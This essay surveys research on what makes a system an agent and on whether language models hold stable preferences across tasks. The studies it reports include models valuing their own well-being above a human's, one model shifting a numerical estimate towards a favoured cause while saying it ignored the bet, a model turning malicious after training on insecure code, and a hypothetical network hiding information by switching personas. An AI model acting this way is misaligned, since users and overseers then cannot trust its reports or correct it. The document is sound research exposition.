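Go right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

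Go left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

In general, going right is better by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.4 here. The best choice depends only on the sign of this product.

| Change in the world | p | q | Advantage of going right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Right |
| Cheese is usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | −0.4 | Left |
| Ice usually sends the mouse the wrong way | 0.25 | 0.9 | −0.4 | Left |
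| Both of these | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Right |
| Cheese is on the right only slightly more often | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Right |

A mouse that switches sides in the second and third rows is adapting to what its actions do, so it counts as an agent. The last row shows that an experimenter can miss an agent by making changes too small to alter its best choice.

The mouse also needs a way to find out about the change. If someone secretly moves the cheese on a single trial, the mouse will go the usual way whether or not it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues therefore make each change last for many trials and look at what the mouse does once it has finished learning.

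### Recovering the agent from experiments

An experimenter can work out that the mouse is the agent, without knowing it in advance, by using a mechanised causal graph, which gives every variable an extra node for the rule that governs it. In the mouse example, the variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Their rules are, respectively, the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual location of the cheese.

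1. Take any two nodes, hold all the others fixed, vary one and watch the other. If it responds, draw an arrow. This produces arrows from the ice and from the cheese's location to the mouse's decision rule.
2. Check whether each response survives when the thing in question has no further consequences. If the mouse got cheese equally often wherever it ended up, it would stop responding to the ice. Its position therefore matters to it only as a means. The cheese has no further consequences in this graph, so the response to the cheese's location passes.
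3. Check whether the response disappears when the choice has no effect. If the mouse's choice no longer influenced its position, it would have no reason to respond to where the cheese was.
4. An arrow that passes both checks points from a goal to a decision. Goals and decisions that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies every decision, goal and agent under five assumptions. Some are demanding, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can set the rule behind any variable at will. The procedure can also require a very large number of experiments. The simplest version of its first step tests each pair of variables under every setting of the others. With 20 two-valued variables, there are 380 ordered pairs and up to 262,144 settings for each. Faster methods exist, but they need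 further assumptions.

The procedure also assumes that different agents have different goals. If a person and a robot assistant share one goal, the procedure merges them into a single agent. It can also split what looks like one agent into two. Many reinforcement learning systems contain an "actor", which picks actions, and a "critic", which predicts the reward each action will bring. The actor aims for a high score from the critic, and the critic aims to predict accurately, so the procedure finds two agents. If the description leaves out the critic, the procedure finds one. Both answers are right at their level of detail. But a diagram that shows the critic as the only agent leads to the false conclusion that the system is not trying to influence its reward.

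Kenton and colleagues also use the method to correct a safety argument. Earlier work had suggested that a recommender system would have no incentive to change its users' opinions if it maximised clicks predicted by a model of each user instead of real clicks. But engineers usually fit such a model to past clicks. If people started to respond differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. This adaptation is a sign that the system influences people in pursuit of its goal.

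### The thermostat and the frozen policy

Suppose someone replaces a room's heater with a cooler. The thermostat will still turn the device on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat does not adapt to the change, so by this definition it is not an agent. However, designers who had known about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together form an agent.

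Kenton and colleagues also conclude that most policies learned by reinforcement are not agents. The policy is frozen after training, so it won't change if its actions begin to have different effects. The training process is an agent, because training again in the changed environment would produce a different policy.

By this result, a finished policy is not an agent because it never changes, whereas the standard theory treats the same unchanging policy as the model of a good agent. The two views are useful for different predictions. The frozen policy is enough to predict every turn a robot vacuum makes on its usual floor. To predict how next year's vacuum will behave if customers switch to thick carpets, one has to include the manufacturer in the analysis.

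In the discussion of *Discovering Agents*, a post introducing the paper of the same name, one reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. The reply was that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution as the thermostat does from its designers. An ant's decision to fight is probably similar. A "proper agent", such as a human, can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

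Critics in the same discussion doubted that the test could find agents in practice, because variables in nature are not labelled as events or as the rules behind them. They also pointed out that a person can change a policy after a single event, so the rule may not stay constant even during one interaction. The reply to the first point was that repeated trials often suggest a natural division between events and rules. The reply to doubts about practicality was that the main value of the work is conceptual, because knowing what experiment would settle a question helps even when nobody can run it.

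### Does a language model pass?

Kenton and colleagues do not apply their test to language models, so we have to infer the answer from their definition. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, like those of the frozen policy. But suppose a user warns a model operating a computer that the labels on the "save" and "delete" buttons are swapped. A capable model will then click the button labelled "delete" when it wants to save. The warning leaves the model's policy unchanged if the policy is the complete mapping from conversations to outputs, because the warning is just another input, but it changes the policy if the policy is the rule the model follows for the rest of the conversation.

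The second reading seems fairer because it matches how Kenton and colleagues treat people. They count humans as agents because humans usually adapt when told that their actions have new consequences, and they mention natural language as an easy way to tell them. One could also describe a person's responses to all possible sentences as a single fixed function, so if telling a person is a fair test, telling a model should be too. On this inference, a language model can pass the test by itself, at least for changes it can learn about within a conversation.

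The closest published judgement comes from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*. They treat adaptation as a matter of degree, using a scale from the philosopher Daniel Dennett whose levels are adapting by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A species may grow warmer fur over many generations, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. They think language models probably belong on the highest level, because the models learn a lot from people during training and can be taught more in a prompt, but they do not run the formal test either. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) adds that even models trained purely by imitation can adapt in context, so this ability does not require training by trial and error.

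Changing behaviour after a warning is not enough, however, because the third step above also requires the response to serve a purpose. Kundu and colleagues' experiment with die rolls suggests that some models might not meet this requirement, since Gemini and Claude Haiku responded to similarity scores that were pure noise. An experimenter who looked only for changes in behaviour could mistake such responses for adaptation.

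### "Agent" or "policy"?

The AI researcher Alex Turner objects to calling trained systems agents before anyone knows how they work. Reinforcement learning researchers were already using the word in 1995, before deep learning, so the name is not evidence that reinforcement learning produces systems that plan. Turner compares the habit to a detective calling a suspect "criminal". Turner proposes the word "policy", which describes only what a system does with its inputs, and would call a system "agentic" only once there is evidence that it plans internally, for example by searching three steps ahead for the actions it predicts will yield the most diamonds.

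Turner leans towards the view that reinforcement learning can tie a network's existing abilities together into the pursuit of goals. His objection is that people have accepted this too readily because the trained network is called an "agent". Using a neutral term is not meant to imply that the network is safe, since even one trained only to predict text might seek power.

A critic of the proposal raised the case of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. It takes in a board position, uses a neural network to search through possible continuations, and puts out a move. Researchers already call the part of that network that suggests moves the "policy", so using the same word for the whole program invites confusion and hides the search. The critic would prefer to keep the textbook word "agent" and point out, where it matters, that such an agent may not plan ahead. Turner replied that a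 policy is any way of acting that depends on the situation, and that Sutton and Barto's definition allows it to involve a search.

Using separate words for the mapping and the computation behind it resolves much of this dispute. AlphaZero's policy is the mapping from positions to moves, and its decision procedure is the network together with the search. The remaining disagreement is about which word misleads people more, which no one has measured.

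Turner's criterion concerns what happens inside a system, while Kenton and colleagues' concerns how the system would respond to change. The two noughts-and-crosses programs from the first section show how these criteria are related. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the program with a table of moves will keep playing moves that lead to three in a row. The program that searches will avoid them as soon as someone updates the rules it searches with. A program that plans can therefore pass Kenton and colleagues' test without retraining, provided that it can learn how the world has changed.

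### Where the agent ends

The boundary around an agent affects the theory even when it doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that programs that play Atari games usually shrink the screen image before the network receives it. One can count the shrinking as part of the agent or the environment. The program plays the same either way, but the optimal value function, which gives the most reward obtainable from each situation, generally differs.

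Jiang's simplest example has two equally likely situations and one available action, which earns a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The learner cannot distinguish the situations and predicts 0.5 in both. If this inability is treated as part of the environment, there is only one situation, with a random reward that averages 0.5, and the prediction is exactly right. If it is treated as part of the agent, the prediction is wrong by 0.5 every time. A standard type of theorem then guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 under the first description, but only −0.5 under the second, which is worthless because rewards are never negative. Jiang derives a different guarantee that does not depend on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn.

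Cartesian frames make the boundary itself an object of study. As Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild define it in *Cartesian Frames* (2021), a frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a function that gives the outcome of each pair. For a driver choosing a route, a frame might look like this, with numbers for how much the driver likes each outcome:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
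|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The same events can fit many frames. If the agent is a football team, the environment is the pitch and the opposing team, but if the agent is one player, the environment also includes the rest of the team. The choice of agent affects what the agent can ensure. Suppose Alice and Bob can each press a button, and a light goes on if either of them does. As a team, they can ensure that the light goes on or that it stays off. Alice alone can ensure that it goes on but not that it stays off, because Bob is now part of the environment.

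Garrabrant and colleagues give exact rules for how such frames relate. A sales department is a "subagent" of its corporation, and a person who has made a commitment, and so has fewer options, is a subagent of their earlier self. They also derive what an agent can observe from the options it has, instead of assuming it. An agent can observe whether it is raining if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of doing one if it rains and the other if it does not.

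Within each frame, the agent is still separate from its environment and free to choose any option. A frame must also give an outcome for every pair of option and environment, which causes trouble in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is never wrong. If the possible environments are "box full" and "box empty", the frame includes the case of taking both boxes and finding the million, which never happens. If the only environment is "an accurate predictor", taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. The theory permits either frame, and the choice between them largely determines whether the agent should take one box or both.

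The theory also doesn't distinguish frames that contain real agents from frames that don't. For example, one can define a frame in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight. The mathematics describes what an agent could do once someone has specified the agent, but it doesn't provide a way to identify one in a neural network.

### Relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes a broader claim about relativity and uses "frame" more loosely. It starts from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. It then argues that each of these properties depends on an arbitrary choice by the observer.

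For the boundary, the paper cites the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person depending on how they are using it. For goals, it considers a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°. An observer can say that its goal is 20°, so some further principle must distinguish real goals from trivial ones. For adaptation, a policy that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, and fixed if only a change in the mapping from inputs to outputs counts. The same question came up with the language model and its mislabelled buttons.

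On the source of action, the paper relies on Kenton and colleagues' admission that their results depend on which variables the experimenter includes. They illustrate this with a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
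| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

Each of these answers is defensible. The designer chose a blueprint to get correct readings, and leaving out one of the variables moves a label to the nearest remaining variable.

The example also shows that this relativity has limits. The first two models agree that a different temperature scale would lead to a different thermometer, and differ only in which variable they call the decision. Speed in physics is also relative to a frame, but equations convert measurements between frames. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* offers no equivalent. It acknowledges that it gives no mathematical definition of a frame, no formal proof of its claim and no rule for choosing between frames, though it suggests that predictive or explanatory power might provide such a rule. The choice would then not be arbitrary, because some frames predict a system's behaviour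 much better than others.

### Optimising systems

A third approach does without a boundary between agent and environment. Flint's *The ground of optimization* describes a closed physical system that contains both the thing doing the optimising and the thing it optimises. The paper defines an optimising system as a process in which part of the universe moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, from a broad range of starting points and despite disturbances on the way. One example is a team of people building a house, who rebuild a wall if a storm knocks it down. The definition doesn't require a line between the builders and the building site, so an anvil falling on a builder counts as a disturbance just as the storm does.

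Kenton and colleagues object that Flint's account leaves open which part of the system is the agent. Flint suggests looking for a part we could alter to give the system a different target, but Kenton and colleagues reply that intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome. Flint may not see this as a failure, since he calls for a theory without agents in his later essay on the pitfalls of the agent model. But it is a problem for an engineer who has to decide which component to inspect or switch off.

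The definition is also broad. In a discussion of the essay, Flint agreed that a large black hole in a galaxy would make the galaxy an optimising system, and concluded that the definition does not yet capture agency. Kenton and colleagues' test excludes the black hole because it would behave the same way even if pulling in stars had a different effect.

Flint's definition doesn't need a line between agent and environment, but it does need one between the system and its disturbances. Another critic showed that moving that line can change whether something counts as an optimising system. On a real billiard table, friction stops the balls in unpredictable positions, so the table seems to have no target. But if friction is treated as a disturbance, the table is an optimising system with full pockets as its target, because without friction the balls would keep moving until nearly all of them had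 fallen in.

### Looking for goals inside

Turner's proposal assumes that researchers could discover a goal inside a system. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt this, and also that behaviour can reveal goals objectively. In their view, measuring a system's goal-directedness shows only how well a particular model fits the system.

Several of their arguments use the mouse. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in the same place whichever way it goes, so a mouse that wants to reach the black hole behaves no differently from one that wanders at random. Even with the cheese back, the mouse's goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. If a second mouse wants the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. The calculations needed to model them grow exponentially with the number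 of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to detect a network's goal from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance. The researchers conclude that so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal that the goal can't be recognised from the weights.

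The experiment is weak evidence about larger systems. A network that sorts points into two groups has a task, but it does not plan or act. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that their choice of classifier might explain the result, although they think the cause is deeper. The experiment also did not test the methods other researchers use to examine a network's internal activity while it runs. Rajcic and Søgaard make a separate argument that applies to any such method. A mouse might find cheese reliably by looking for something yellow, in which case part of what makes cheese its goal is in the world, not in its brain. They also cite research in which brain cells in mice tracked progress through a task, apparently without needing a separate representation of the goal.

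Experiments in the style of Kenton and colleagues can answer some of these questions without finding a goal inside the system. Swapping the cheese for another piece tests whether the mouse wants that particular piece or any cheese, and dyeing the cheese blue tests whether the mouse follows the colour. There will always be finer distinctions left to test, and no experiment can separate goals that would lead to the same behaviour in every situation. But unlike passive observation, these experiments can rule out many of the possibilities.

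MacDermott and colleagues suggest defining an agent's goal by the changes it adapts to. If a language model changes its answers to suit each user's political leanings, for example, its goal may be to please the user. They then define coherence as how similar the goal is across an agent's decisions. Researchers can therefore measure an agent's unity rather than assume it, by running the same kind of test on many of its decisions and seeing whether the results point to one goal or several.

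## Language models whose preferences shift with the task

A language model uses the same weights to draft a news article, a school essay or a computer program. If it also has a single set of preferences, its choices in one task should help to predict its choices in another. Researchers have tested for a single set of preferences by having models choose between thousands of pairs of options, then looking for one scale of values that fits the choices. Such a scale usually fits well within one setting but less well across settings, and it can be a poor predictor of how much effort a model will make.

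### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two possible outcomes they would prefer, using pairs drawn from a set of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever comes first.

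From the answers they estimated the probability that a model picks x over y. They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these probabilities, using a method that L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. The method assumes that an outcome's utility varies a little each time the model considers it, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². On each question, the model picks the option whose utility happens to be higher. This gives

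P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. For example, if x has a mean utility of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both variances are 1, the model picks x 76% of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the formula matches the observed choices as closely as possible.

Utilities can be fitted to any set of answers, so the test is how accurately they predict choices, and they did so more accurately for larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models also tended to act on their utilities,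 naming their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

Fitted utilities also imply exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of N units of a good,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

and calculated how many units of one good have the same utility as a given amount of another. They found that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. These rates are sensitive to small changes in utility. If two goods have the same a, a gap of 2.3a between their values of b gives an exchange rate of ten to one, while a gap of 1.6a gives only five to one.

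Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have coherent value systems that nobody designed. Their main evidence was models' stated preferences, but answering "A" has no consequences for the model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. A model might choose between a shorter and a longer list of words to alphabetise, or between two pieces of professional work, and then had to start on the one it chose. Here too, more capable models had stronger preferences, with fewer cycles among them. Nearly all the models preferred questions that led to the kind of text they produce when free to write about anything, and all of them avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

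### The same choice in five settings

These results support unity only if the preferences persist when the task changes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, capitalisation and phrasing of their questions and put unrelated text before them, but did not vary the task the model was doing when it chose.

Trhlik and colleagues asked five models the same pairwise questions in five settings, collecting over 1.2 million choices. In four settings, the prompt told the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and that it had to choose between two options as part of the task. The fifth, "neutral" setting contained only the question. The model could reason briefly before answering. No prompt told it to play a different character.

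In the first experiment, five models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four traits were matters of opinion, such as which country has better "vibes" or cooler people. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, have published measures. For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the model chose differently between the two settings in each of ten pairs, which made 300 comparisons. They found significant shifts in 111 (37%). Chance alone would produce about 15 at the threshold they used.

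In their second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues used 50 outcomes in the style of Mazeika and colleagues, from curing Alzheimer's disease to owing a dollar. They fitted a separate set of utilities in each setting, with the utility of "no change" fixed at zero.

| Model | Country comparisons with a significant shift (of 60) | Utility rankings with a significant shift | Median change in exchange rates |
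|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 12.0% | 1.69-fold |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 17.4% | 2.15-fold |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 29.4% | 2.33-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 17.6% | 2.49-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 33.0% | 3.68-fold |

The broad ordering of outcomes was stable. The correlation between a model's rankings in two settings averaged 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. A single utility function is enough to tell whether a model would rather prevent a nuclear war or receive $100.

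The details were less stable, with about 61% of outcomes changing rank significantly between at least two settings. The rankings of world events such as nuclear war changed least, while those of animal welfare, human life and the AI's own preservation changed most. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings. A safety evaluator who used only one of these settings could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the others.

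The right-hand column of the table concerns ratios between the utilities of two outcomes. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided the largest of the five ratios by the smallest. The median result was 2.47, averaged across models. The value of a human life relative to a large sum of money changed by a factor of about 1.9. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of a typical change of setting, because the largest of five estimates will exceed the smallest even if they differ only because of noise. For the median pair of outcomes, the average change between two settings was a factor of 1.55.

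To check whether any change to the prompt would have had the same effect, Trhlik and colleagues repeated the country experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with paraphrased questions and with different settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Paraphrasing produced significant shifts in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%), and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5%), which is no more than chance would produce. For the same model, changing the task had produced significant shifts in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). The controls covered only one model, and wording can matter more for others. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments described earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating when researchers restated similarity scores as differences.

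All five models favoured countries of the Global South more than usual when writing a video script, and countries of the Global North more than usual in the neutral setting, where they were asked bare questions. An earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini used only bare questions and concluded that the model had a built-in bias towards the Global North. Bare questions would have exaggerated any such bias in the five models here. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the neutral prompt is one more context and should not serve as a baseline.

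Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was the most sensitive to the setting, and the smallest model was the least sensitive. Five models from different makers are too few to establish a trend. If the trend is real, it is compatible with the finding that larger models are more coherent. A capable model may have an orderly set of preferences in each setting and also notice more of the differences between settings. A weaker model's answers may be so noisy that they hide real shifts.

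### When a model can answer "it depends"

Economists distinguish stated from revealed preferences because people often say they value one thing and then choose another. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, to investigate how far this gap depends on the method of asking.

For the stated ranking, a model compared the values two at a time in the abstract. For the revealed ranking, it chose between actions in 3,000 detailed dilemmas, where each action favored some values over others. Mahajan and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the two rankings under three sets of rules.

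When models had to pick a side every time, the correlation varied widely between them and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. Allowing "equal preference" or "depends" as answers to the abstract questions raised the correlation for most models, to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Allowing these answers to the dilemmas as well lowered it to around zero or below for many models.

The rankings use only decisive answers, which explains both changes. Letting a model abstain from abstract comparisons removes the ones on which it had no firm view, and its remaining views predict its choices better. But many models also abstained from most dilemmas when they could, and some from nearly all of them, which left too few decisive choices to support a ranking. The near-zero correlations are therefore weak evidence that the models act against their stated values, and better evidence that many models have no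 complete ranking of the 16 values.

Fitting utilities to forced choices can hide preferences that shift with the task. Mazeika and colleagues' method partly allows for indifference, since a model that picks each option half the time gets equal utilities for both. But the method cannot represent a model whose choice depends on the circumstances. Such a model could also pick each option about half the time and look indifferent, or the wording of the question could suggest one set of circumstances and make its preference look firm.

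Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before it faced the dilemmas. This helped a few models slightly and made many others less consistent, including every Claude model. However, all the dilemmas were hypothetical, so the models' choices had no consequences. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier study for treating answers to imaginary cases as revealed preferences, and the same objection applies here.

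### Preferences that do not become incentives

One might expect a model to work harder to bring about outcomes that matter to it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities for outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting particular policies, using the same method as Mazeika and colleagues. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held out from the fit.

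The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which version was better without seeing what was at stake. The experiment produced 8,400 pairs. Zhou and Ackerman ran similar comparisons with other changes to the prompt.

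| First version | Second version | How often the first won |
|---|---|---|
| Winning funds a preferred outcome | Winning funds a less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Prompt urges the model to do its best | No such urging | 76.8% |
| Prompt calls the model "world-class" | Prompt calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and no combination of model and task showed a reliable improvement. By contrast, urging the model to do its best helped in 25 of 28 combinations.

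A plain exhortation raised the quality of the models' work, but a preferred outcome did not raise it above the same baseline. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than a competition with nothing at stake, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. Effort may be no burden to a model, and even the less preferred outcomes usually involved saving lives, so a model that cared about them might write as well as possible in both cases. The improvement after exhortation is evidence against this explanation, because it shows that the models had room to improve. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost.

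Other experiments suggest that models' values do affect their work. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause. In one case, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while repeatedly stating that it was ignoring the bet.

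Betley and colleagues also asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities for a user who could not decide. For GPT-5.5, how often it picked an activity correlated at about 0.8 with how much it said it liked that activity. The model might instead have been choosing what it thought was good for the user, since its ratings of user welfare predicted its picks almost as well. Across the models, stated liking usually predicted picks slightly better. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

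That last result seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's, but the situations differ. A model that wants money to go to a good cause can simply give a lower number, and one that favours a recipient can try the transfer again. In the writing competition, it would have to write a better essay and then depend on a judge and a sponsor for the outcome. The models may respond to a preference only when the action that serves it is obvious. Nobody has tested this explanation by keeping the task the same and varying how directly the action leads to the outcome. Until someone does, a fitted utility function is best read as a summary of the kind of choices it was fitted to.

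### Preferences that belong to a character

It can be hard to decide which part of a system is the agent, as the previous section described. A language model adds another candidate, a character that exists only in the text the network produces. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this character is usually the right thing to study. All three work at Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

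Their account follows the two stages of training. In the first, a network learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of books, articles and online discussions. Representing what a character in a story believes and wants helps the network predict what that character will say, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. In the second stage, developers train the network on dialogues between a user and an AI assistant, rewarding helpful and honest replies. Marks and colleagues think this mainly refines one persona, which they call the Assistant. On this view, the statement "Claude dislikes harmful requests" describes the Assistant, while the network is more like the author who writes the Assistant's lines.

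Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code, and the models also began to express a wish to harm people. This makes sense if the network treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character, rather than only learning a skill from it, since someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. When the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it no longer suggests malice, and the training does not have the wider effect.

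Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the networks. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how much the model is behaving like an AI assistant. The same direction exists before the second stage of training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters. Certain conversations, such as emotional ones, can push a model's activity away from the Assistant end of this direction, and the model then behaves less like the Assistant.

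This account can explain why preferences are stable in some ways and not in others. Most conversations elicit the same Assistant character, so the same broad priorities recur. The account also fits the results on effort. Calling the model a world-class essayist changes the character it simulates, and urging it to do its best changes what a conscientious assistant would write, but a sponsor's promise changes neither.

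The shifts between settings have two possible explanations. Asking for a Reddit post may move the network from the Assistant towards a persona that resembles a Reddit user and has different preferences. Or the Assistant may remain and write what a Reddit user might say, as a ghostwriter does for a client. Trhlik and colleagues lean towards something like the first explanation. They suggest that each setting activates different judgements, which the network learned from different parts of its training text.

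An account that allows for both stability and change risks fitting any result unless researchers can identify the active persona without looking at the choices they want to explain. The direction that Lu and colleagues found might let them do this. If a model's internal activity moves away from the Assistant end of that direction when the model writes a Reddit post, and moves furthest in the cases where its choices change most, that supports the first explanation. If the choices change but the activity doesn't move, the ghostwriter explanation is more likely.

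### Is there anything behind the persona?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They describe a range of views about the network. At one extreme, the network has no aims of its own and runs the Assistant much as an operating system runs a program. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could stop doing so.

On an intermediate view, the network contains a simple mechanism that switches between personas. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate Alice most of the time and Bob when the Olympics come up. Neither character lies, but the system as a whole conceals information it contains. A researcher who studied Alice's and Bob's values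 separately would find both honest and miss the deception.

In one experiment, the Assistant's preferences appeared in text outside its own turns. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if a coin landed heads and one it dislikes if it landed tails. They stopped the message just before the result and let the network continue it. The network wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, it favored the result that led to the preferred task, even when that result was tails. Before its second stage of training, the network typically gave the two results about equal probability.

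The user, not the Assistant, was supposed to be speaking, so a network that only predicted the user's words should have had no reason to favour either result. Its preference for one is evidence against the purest version of the engine view, but Marks and colleagues describe how several other views, including a looser engine view, could explain it. The network may have acquired preferences that mirror the Assistant's, the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or the network may have learned to write stories that go the way the Assistant would like.

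Marks and colleagues also expect the balance of evidence to change. Systems that learn chess or Go from scratch by trial and error pursue goals without imitating any character, so this kind of training can produce agency that has nothing to do with personas. As developers do more of it on language models, the second stage of training may add more that is new. Marks and colleagues report no sign that their account became less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they think it could in future.

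### Genre, values or one rule

The ghostwriter explanation is the main reason to doubt that Trhlik and colleagues measured the models' values at all. A ghostwriter can write speeches for rival candidates without changing political views. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects, and say their findings hold either way. The findings do hold for readers of the resulting articles, who get a different slant whatever the cause, but they are less useful for predicting what a model will do when it acts for itself.

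Genre cannot easily explain all of these shifts, however. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the question of which of two countries has the higher life expectancy differently in six of the ten pairs of settings, even though the correct answer is the same in an essay as in a video script. Across all the models, 31% of comparisons on the two factual traits showed a significant shift, compared with 40% on matters of opinion. The factual shifts moved the average gap between the Global North and South by only 0.4 places in the ranking, compared with 1.9 for matters of opinion. Some of the sensitivity may therefore be related to how a model reasons in each setting. For instance, the models tended to settle on an answer about halfway through their reasoning when writing news, but not until the last third in the neutral setting.

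Choices with consequences would be a better test of values than choices in a draft. Researchers could combine the two methods by having models carry out the tasks they choose, as Wang and colleagues did, in several settings. They could also look at what models do when they have real access to computers, as in the security tests that the next section describes.

Even if the preferences really change, a fixed procedure may still explain them, since shifts that follow a pattern could come from one rule that takes the task as an input. People's choices depend on circumstances too, and a shopper who buys expensive chocolate as a treat and cheap chocolate for baking is not inconsistent. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that language models follow the same pattern. Every model tested chose a premium option more often when the prompt suggested pleasure than when it suggested practical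 use, on average more than twice as often.

As the first section explained, such a rule always exists, so the useful question is whether a short one predicts well. Separate utilities for 50 outcomes in five settings require 245 numbers, with "no change" fixed at zero in each setting. A shorter rule could use 73 numbers, with one set of 49 utilities and an adjustment for each of the six types of outcome in each of the four writing tasks. This rule could represent a model whose utilities for money outcomes rise whenever it writes for Reddit. But it would keep the order of outcomes within each type the same in every setting, and that order often changed. Qwen3's rankings of human-life outcomes in the two settings that differed most had a correlation of only 0.42.

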